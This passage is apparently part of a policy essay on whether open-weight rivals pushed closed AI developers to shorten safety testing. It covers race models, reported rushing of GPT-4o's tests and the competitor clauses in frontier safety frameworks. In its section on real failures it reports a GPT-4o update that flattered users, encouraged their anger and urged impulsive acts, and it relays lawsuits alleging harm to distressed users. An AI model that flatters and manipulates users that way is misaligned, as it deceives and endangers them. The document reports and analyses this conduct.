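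The companies also lost a much smaller share of revenue than of traffic. In mid-2025 the average token cost about eight times as much on closed models as on open ones. At those prices, closed models would earn 93% of the revenue with 62% of the tokens, and 71% with 23%. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, by editing one line of code. Large firms on negotiated contracts and people who use ChatGPT directly don't appear in the data, and they probably left more slowly.

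Still, customers treat open and closed models as substitutes. Björkegren cites earlier research on one marketplace, where their shares changed with their relative prices and capabilities.

By 2026, closed developers had lost business to open models, at least among customers who could switch easily. In early 2025, the damage was mostly to their reputation. For example, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store, and Altman conceded that OpenAI's lead would shrink.

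### What a delay costs

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a leading version's share of revenue falls by about 7% a week. That gives its developer a reason to hurry, whether its rivals are open or closed. If the share falls because rivals keep improving, a new model also loses value while its launch is delayed. A three-week delay would then lose the model's three most valuable weeks, or about 19% of its lifetime revenue in a market of constant size. The loss would be about 13% if the market grew as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue has, and smaller still if the developer's previous model kept selling in the meantime.

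METR worked on GPT-5 for roughly three weeks, and testing for that long is expensive if no other work can go on at the same time. The cost also depends on what customers use the model for. A leading version loses half its share of programming work in nine weeks and half its share of role-play in about seven months, while the researchers found no decline in translation. A company that earns most of its money from coding, as Anthropic does, therefore has more to lose by waiting than one whose customers mainly want translations.

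This gives developers a motive, but the documented effects of open releases on launch dates are small. R1 may have brought o3-mini forward by up to a week, and K3 may have brought Claude Opus 5 forward by a few days.

### Competition can set the whole calendar

Zhang and colleagues built a simple model of launch timing, a "release game", in which competition determines how often developers launch, so looking for individual launches whose dates changed may be the wrong approach.

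The researchers modelled two identical developers competing while the research frontier advances. Each month, a developer can pay a fixed cost to release a model at the frontier, or wait while its current model falls another month behind. Customers move towards the better model about as strongly as they do on OpenRouter. The researchers looked for a stable pattern, in which neither developer could earn more by changing its own timing. The table gives the release cost as a share of the leading developers' combined annual revenue.

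| Cost of a release | Releases per developer per year | Typical wait after the rival's release |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 1 month |
| 0.6% | 4 | 2 months |
| 0.8% | 4 | 2 months |
| 1–3% | No stable pattern | – |
| 4% | 1.5 | 6 months |
| 6% | 1.2 | 5 months |

The developers never launch in the same month because a lead is worth much more than a tie. The researchers estimate that a developer with 27% of the market would reach 46% if it moved moderately ahead of equal rivals, and would drop to 14% if it fell behind by the same amount. A developer therefore profits more from overtaking its rival, or from skipping a release to save its cost, than from matching the rival.

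In this game, when a release costs 0.4% to 0.8% of annual revenue, each developer launches one or two months after its rival, year after year, and no launch comes earlier than planned. If real developers behave similarly, comparing planned and actual dates would miss most of the effect of competition.

We can learn much less about safety from the game. The researchers describe the fixed cost as covering "evaluation, safety work, serving setup", but they chose its size partly by looking at what frontier training runs cost, so testing may be only a small part of it. When the cost falls from 0.6% to 0.4%, releases rise from four a year to six, which suggests that a developer could launch more often if it spent less on tests. But no developer in the game can make that choice, because the cost is the same for every release. The work it covers also takes no time, and a badly tested model does no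 damage. This is also why a planner who cared about customers as well as profits would want even more launches than competition produces, about 12 a year at the lower costs. That result isn't evidence that real developers should hurry, because the game leaves out the harm from hurrying.

The game also doesn't show what happens when a strong open model suddenly appears. Both players are closed developers, and the open alternative always stays the same distance behind the frontier.

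A stronger open rival could slow launches down. Zhang and colleagues prove that, at fixed prices, a stronger rival reduces the extra profit a developer gets from improving its own model, provided the developer has less than about two thirds of the market. If open models cut the gain from every launch by a third, the fixed cost of a launch would rise by half relative to that gain, so the developer would wait longer between launches. Economic theory alone therefore doesn't establish that open competition makes closed developers launch sooner.

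### A race in which developers choose how safe to be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the classic model of a race in which teams choose how safe to be. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability level drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

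A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values another team's success depends on "enmity". At an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at an enmity of 0, it doesn't care which team succeeds.

If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, every team chooses the same level of safety:

safety = maximum capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

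If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With a maximum capability of 2, an enmity of 1 and three teams, safety is two thirds. To see why, suppose one team lowers its safety by 0.01:

- Its chance of winning rises by 0.005. Winning is worth two thirds more to it than losing to a successful rival, so it gains about 0.0033.
- It would have won a third of the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now 0.01 more likely. It loses about 0.0033.

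The gain and the loss cancel out, so no team has a reason to change. The same formula gives these results for other numbers of teams:

| Teams | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 60% |

In this model, an open developer joining two closed ones raises the risk of disaster from zero to one third, while one joining four closed ones raises it by only ten percentage points. OpenAI already had several closed rivals by 2025, including Google, Anthropic and xAI, so an additional open rival would have raised the risk by less than the first few rivals did. When enmity between developers is 0.5 instead of 1, even four developers choose complete safety.

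Armstrong and colleagues also calculated that when every team knows how capable the others are, the leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead over the second team divided by enmity. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead accepts a 50% chance of disaster, and one that is 0.2 ahead accepts 80%. An open model makes the leader less careful only if it is the leader's closest rival. K3 ranked behind two closed models when it came out, so it would have made no difference to the leader. R1 is more likely to have had this effect because it nearly matched o1 in mathematics and science.

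Anyone can measure the abilities of an open-weight model, so open releases also give competitors more information. In Armstrong and colleagues' theoretical model, risk is lowest when nobody knows anything about capabilities. Later theorists have found that secrecy can also be harmful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

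The percentages in this example shouldn't be applied to launches of ordinary products, because the first team to finish the race takes the only prize. A company that launches a chatbot a month late loses some customers and may win them back with its next model, so it has much less reason to take risks. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that companies in a race will tend to invest less in safety, but that other forces can raise safety to a level that regulators and consumers accept.

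*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played an AI development race in pairs. In each round, a player chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

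The predictions the researchers had registered in advance failed. People chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then noticed that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. The evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people take risks. That effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

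If companies behave like these players, a rival that skips safety tests could encourage others to skip them too. Moonshot launched K3 without publishing any safety results. The players, however, were individuals in a short game, with no safety staff, regulators or customers.

### The hurry began before the strong open models

The best-documented case of shortened safety testing is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, two months before Llama 3.1 and eight months before R1.

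The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reports that three people told the Washington Post that members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks, because the company's leaders had already set the launch date. OpenAI had also invited staff to the launch party before the tests began. In the Sun Journal's reprint of the Post's article, a member of the team responsible for the tests said that a week had been enough to complete them but that the timing was "squeezed". Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson admitted the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied cutting corners.

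Several lawsuits allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to get ahead of a closed rival, Google. According to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, complaints from November 2025 allege that Altman learned Google would present its new Gemini model on 14 May and ordered OpenAI to launch GPT-4o on the 13th. Florida makes a similar claim and says the change of date made "proper safety testing impossible", according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*.

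Another suit, brought by the parents of the teenager Adam Raine, alleges that OpenAI first planned to release GPT-4o in late 2024. The source is *AI Company Rushed Safety Testing, Contributed to Teen’s Death, Parents Allege*, an article in Daily Citizen, which is published by the campaign group Focus on the Family. If the allegation is true, Google's event brought the launch forward by several months, far more than anyone has suggested for R1 or K3. No court seems to have tested the allegation yet.

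Some former employees' complaints go back further. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, described a pattern of safety work that was "rushed and not very solid" because the company wanted to meet a launch date.

Sources in the Financial Times investigation of April 2025 also named mainly closed rivals. They said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Google and xAI sold closed models, but Meta was still publishing the weights of its main models, so the account includes one open-weight rival. It doesn't mention DeepSeek, which had released R1 less than three months earlier.

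R1 is more likely to have changed the launch date of o3-mini than that of any other model, but OpenAI had invited outside testers for o3-mini a month before R1's release. Even if OpenAI launched o3-mini a week early, it could have saved that week by preparing its servers or marketing faster, rather than by shortening testing.

METR's time with OpenAI's models didn't fall after R1 either. It had about a week with o1-preview before R1, about a week with GPT-4.5 after it, and longer with o3 and GPT-5. METR is only one evaluator, and OpenAI may have cut its own tests, but if R1 had greatly shortened testing, METR's time should have fallen too.

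A developer can also test too little without any competition. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), a single company provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit, because one whose chatbot makes fewer costly mistakes gains an advantage over the others. The provider may invest too little, even though it has no rival, because other companies receive part of the benefit. A short testing period is therefore not in itself a sign of competition, although Tsoy deals with everyday errors, not catastrophes.

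### What open rivals may have added

Open competition may still have shortened testing, since a developer that already feels pressure from Google can feel more when DeepSeek arrives. Suppose a developer would test a model for ten weeks with no rivals, four weeks with only closed rivals, and three weeks with both closed and open rivals. Closed competition then accounts for six of the seven lost weeks, but open competition still removes one, which may have been valuable.

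Companies also rarely disclose their planned launch dates. If OpenAI had shortened its whole schedule in the spring of 2025 because it expected more models like R1, each launch would have met its new date, and outsiders would have seen nothing unusual. Similarly, a developer might decide months before a launch to hire fewer testers or allow less time for outside evaluation, and no single open release would appear to be the reason.

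This is a fair explanation of why good evidence might be missing, but it would apply equally if open models had made no difference to testing. Some public evidence also suggests that competition did not shorten testing. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for more safety tests while Chinese developers were publishing strong open models, and it delayed GPT-6 Astra shortly after K3 came out.

Open-weight rivals probably added to the pressure to shorten testing from 2025 onwards, especially in 2026, when they started to take a large share of traffic. But OpenAI was already shortening its tests before 2025, and competition with Google and other closed developers is enough to explain why.

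### Did short testing let real problems through?

The failure that OpenAI has explained most fully is a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The model praised people too readily, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, saw by the 27th that something was wrong, and began to withdraw it on the 28th.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's flattery to several training changes that had each looked useful. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery.

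Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and it decided to trust the users over the experts, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

Running the same tests for longer would probably not have changed much, because they measured the wrong things, but more time might have helped the experts work out what was bothering them. OpenAI later promised to test for flattery, to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch, and to add an extra trial with volunteers in some cases. The extra trial takes time, so OpenAI seems to have accepted that its process was too short as well as too narrow.

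OpenAI mentions no deadline and no competitor in its account. The omission alone doesn't show that it took its time, since a company has little reason to admit that it hurried. But the update was one of a routine series, OpenAI had made five large ones in a year, and there is no sign that it timed this one to answer a rival. If OpenAI rewarded popular answers because it was afraid of losing users, it had at least as much reason to fear losing them to Google as to DeepSeek's free app. Nobody with knowledge of the decision has mentioned either company.

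The lawsuits over GPT-4o describe far more serious harm. Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025) reports that plaintiffs in seven California cases allege that ChatGPT contributed to suicides and psychological injuries and that OpenAI limited its safety tests to release GPT-4o sooner. The Raine family's lawyer told Fortune (2025) that their trial would examine whether OpenAI had rushed out a dangerous product "to try to win the AI race". The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman personally overruled the safety team. All of these claims come from the plaintiffs' side.

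Even if OpenAI did rush the tests, a longer period might not have prevented these harms. The tests it reportedly squeezed into a week were for catastrophic risks, which have little to do with how a chatbot affects a distressed person over months of conversation. In May 2025, a year after the launch, OpenAI wrote that it had still not made its research on emotional reliance part of its pre-release checks. But Florida alleges that safety staff asked for more time to study how GPT-4o could harm users. If so, a later launch might have led them to develop a test for emotional reliance.

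The public record of failures is also incomplete. A developer may quietly fix a fault that testers should have found, and someone who uses a model to prepare an attack has no reason to report it. An investigator would need internal documents to connect a particular failure with open competition. The documents would have to show that the developer cut a test to meet a date it had chosen because of an open model, and that the test would have caught the fault. No such documents seem to be public. The GPT-4o cases may make some of OpenAI's records public, but they concern a launch that came before Llama 3.1 and R1.

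## Safety rules that take account of competitors

A developer can also respond to rivals through its written safety rules. Most large developers have published safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that set out their policies on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Unlike most launch plans, these documents are public, so anyone can read what a competitor would have to do before the developer lowered its own standards.

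### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two danger levels. A "High" model would make known kinds of severe harm much easier to cause, and a "Critical" one would make new kinds possible. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development.

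In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about other developers. It applies if another frontier developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in the same area, such as biology, on four conditions:

- it has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did
- it judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
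- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to back this up

The clause covers safeguards, such as refusals and monitoring, and doesn't mention testing. OpenAI could shorten tests without invoking the clause, because the framework sets no minimum testing time. The company promises outside evaluation only for models it thinks need deeper tests, and only "when available and feasible".

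OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, so a dangerous open model could affect the decision. OpenAI doesn't have to announce this or keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Rivals' models can't change the danger level OpenAI assigns to its own, at least in biology. OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, before any of these models existed. A model that meets the threshold for High is still rated High even if people can download many similar ones.

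### Would an open-weight model trigger the clause?

An open-weight model at the High level would almost certainly trigger it. OpenAI describes three main defences against malicious users: making the model refuse harmful requests and resist tricks, monitoring use and stopping offenders, and limiting access to trusted people. None of these works once people can download the weights, retrain the model and run it unobserved. Anthropic recognised the same problem in the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, warning in a footnote that a model might be unable to pass the required red-teaming if its weights were public.

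An open developer can still remove dangerous knowledge before publishing a model, as Moonshot tried to do with the hacking data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If this works, the model may never reach the High level, in which case the clause wouldn't apply.

Two of the four conditions are easier to meet when the rival's model is open-weight. OpenAI can download the model, fine-tune it and measure how dangerous it is, which it can't do with a closed model. Almost any working safeguard is more protective than none, so OpenAI could remove most of its protections and still meet the fourth condition. The main obstacle would be the second condition, which requires that overall risk not meaningfully increase, as judged by OpenAI itself.

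OpenAI doesn't seem to have invoked the clause, since it would have had to say so publicly and no such announcement seems to exist. Instead, it tightened Astra's safeguards in August 2026, a month after Kimi K3 went on sale. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns for the first time, as its framework required for a Critical model. An open model with hacking abilities like Astra's might have given OpenAI a reason to use the clause, but the best open models were probably still months behind.

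### Critics and OpenAI's defence

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions the day after OpenAI published the clause. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the clause showed that competition, not safety, governed the company's decisions.

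Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but he was objecting to a different change. OpenAI had stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned versions of its models. It still gives fine-tuning as an example of suitable testing for models whose weights it plans to publish, and it tested gpt-oss this way. Adler was glad overall that OpenAI had updated the framework.

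Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) make a broader criticism in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. OpenAI's leaders can reject the safety group's recommendations, although a board committee oversees their decisions.

OpenAI's defence is that a rival's unprotected model raises the risk whatever OpenAI does, and limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. OpenAI says in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would first check the facts, publicly admit the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions have some value, especially the public admission, which would be embarrassing. But Marcus is right that OpenAI's requirements depend partly on its competitors.

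### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic had a similar clause six months before OpenAI. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

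Anthropic reasoned that in such a case its own contribution to the risk "would be small", so it might lower its requirements. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI, it didn't promise to stay safer than the rival.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made an exception for rivals that didn't make similar commitments, but the exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the policy as a firm promise to pause if Anthropic couldn't make a model safe enough. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post explaining the later rewrite, concedes that this impression was easy to get but points out that the policy had always included the exception.

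On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons:

- Tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act.
- Governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The highest level of security against theft, for instance, was "currently not possible" according to the research institute RAND.

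Anthropic also argued that if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Competition was one of several reasons for the rewrite, and Anthropic's argument applies to closed and open developers alike. Anthropic said the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so the rewrite wasn't a response to a particular model. It also came almost five months before Kimi K3.

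Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. But it now only recommends some stronger measures to the whole industry, such as security that could stop a foreign state from stealing a model. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it saw fit.

### How one careless developer could switch off Anthropic's promises

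In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. The term roughly means a model that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or double the speed of AI progress.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will follow soon. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor that has such a model or will soon have one can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

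Suppose an open developer is about to publish a highly capable model with no effective safeguards. Anthropic would then have no clear lead, and not all of its competitors would be careful, so neither promise would apply. It says it would still "strongly consider" waiting. But a single careless developer, open or closed, is enough to release it from both promises. Anthropic doesn't define "soon", so it is unclear how close that developer would have to be.

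Anthropic has set conditions on using competitors as a justification. If it thinks the industry's risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must explain its reasoning in a public risk report. It must also compare itself with competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company.

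Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favorably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing comparable risk reports.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's rule is looser than either of these. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company considers the safeguards on other public models, among other factors, when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. Google reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. Google doesn't promise to announce such a decision or to stay ahead of the other developer.

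Google can also judge its protection against the theft of model weights good enough if it matches what others apply to similar models. Open developers let anyone copy their weights, so matching them would require almost no protection. But Google doesn't list rival models among the factors it considers when deciding whether to release a model that could automate AI research. This makes sense, because much of the danger from such a model comes from how its developer uses it.

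Google DeepMind (2025) had already called security a collective-action problem, meaning that one company's precautions achieve much less if others don't take them. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the 2026 version of the framework as an improvement but notes its "limited external accountability".

Under its February 2025 framework, Meta assesses whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. On a plain reading, a capability that people can already download elsewhere might not count as unique. xAI's August 2025 framework sets some limits as test scores. For example, a model must answer fewer than one in 20 questions from a set of dangerous requests. A rival's release doesn't change that limit, though xAI can revise it.

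| Developer | What a rival has to do | Main condition for using it as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from April 2025 | Build or release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Pass a danger threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Admit the overall risk and press for regulation |
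| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Pose risks that make Anthropic's own contribution look small | Publish the reasoning; board and trust approve if it plays a major role |
| Google, April 2026 | Offer a similarly capable public model with few safeguards | None specific to rivals |

### The argument from marginal risk

All these passages rely on the idea of marginal risk, the risk that one more model adds to the risk from tools that already exist. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success with a search engine, 5% with the best open model and 6% with a slightly better closed model without safeguards. Before the open model came out, perfect safeguards on the closed model would have lowered the attacker's chance by four percentage points. Now they would lower it by only one, because the attacker can use the open model instead. The safeguards still cost as much to run and sometimes block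 biologists and security researchers with legitimate questions.

The argument is sound for a capability that people can already download, but much weaker for a new frontier model that can do things no open model can. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity, so safeguards on a new closed model probably give defenders about that long to fix the flaws it can find.

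A bigger objection is that every developer can use the same argument. Suppose two closed developers each build a model that, without safeguards, would raise the attacker's chance of success from 5% to 10%. If one removes its safeguards, the other can correctly say that removing its own adds no risk. Once both have done so, neither can bring the risk back down by restoring its safeguards alone.

OpenAI's fourth condition would limit how far standards fall if everyone followed it, because two developers can't each be more protective than the other. Standards would stop falling just above those of the least careful developer. But if that developer has published its weights, its model may have almost no safeguards left, so others could meet the condition with very few. Google's rule has no such limit, though Google might still decide that the overall risk was too high.

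### What the law requires in 2026

Laws and government agreements limit how far developers can loosen their rules, but only the European code gives a minimum testing time.

| Rules | Status | Minimum testing time | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The Act is binding; companies choose whether to sign the code | 20 working days for most of the gravest risks, under the code | The most capable ones have the same main safety duties as closed models |
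| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Binding | None | No exemption |
| US framework for government access | Voluntary | None; access of up to 30 days before release | Terms not public |

The EU AI Act spares open-source models some paperwork unless they pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act also applies to foreign companies that offer models in Europe. A developer that hasn't signed the code can show in other ways that it complies, so the 20 days aren't a universal minimum.

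California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It doesn't set the standard the framework must meet, so a developer could write a competitor clause into its framework and then legally lower its safeguards. The fine for a violation is at most $1 million, which is small compared with the sales a developer might lose by delaying a flagship model. The main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a smaller open-weight developer can be exempt.

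The California law restricts the marginal-risk argument in one way. A developer assessing catastrophic risk can leave out information that is publicly available elsewhere, but not if the only other source is another AI model, such as an open-weight rival.

OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with both sets of rules. It contains no competitor clause. Under it, OpenAI won't release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. This requirement would still apply if OpenAI invoked the competitor clause in its Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI decides for itself what is acceptable. It can also change the document, as long as it publishes any material changes and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI sets no minimum testing time here either.

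OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. It has since asked California for stricter rules. *Pacing our model development* describes OpenAI's proposal to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, as well as after release.

The American framework comes from an executive order of June 2026, which invites developers to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company could give the government two days and stay within the framework. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, and OpenAI did limit the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing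 to release details in early November. The government can ask an American developer of open-weight models to wait, but it has little power over a Chinese company that publishes weights abroad.

### Proposals to slow down together

A developer that fears falling behind might accept a delay if its rivals did too. OpenAI described its two-week pause in August as "pacing model development". On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that a laboratory would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would change over time.

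OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10 for that word, and a better model scores lower. Anyone can measure the perplexity of an open-weight model, but for a closed model, outsiders would usually have to rely on the developer's figures.

Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with others on the problem. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results and can make it more capable without improving its text prediction.

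An agreement among "labs" could include open developers, but none seems to have joined. Neither company seems to have explained what would happen if open developers refused. Open developers would also find it harder to show that their safeguards were adequate.

If closed developers stopped at a limit and Moonshot didn't, Moonshot might catch up in about three months, judging by the 93-day lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It could take longer if open developers learn partly from closed models' answers, because they would have no better closed model to copy.
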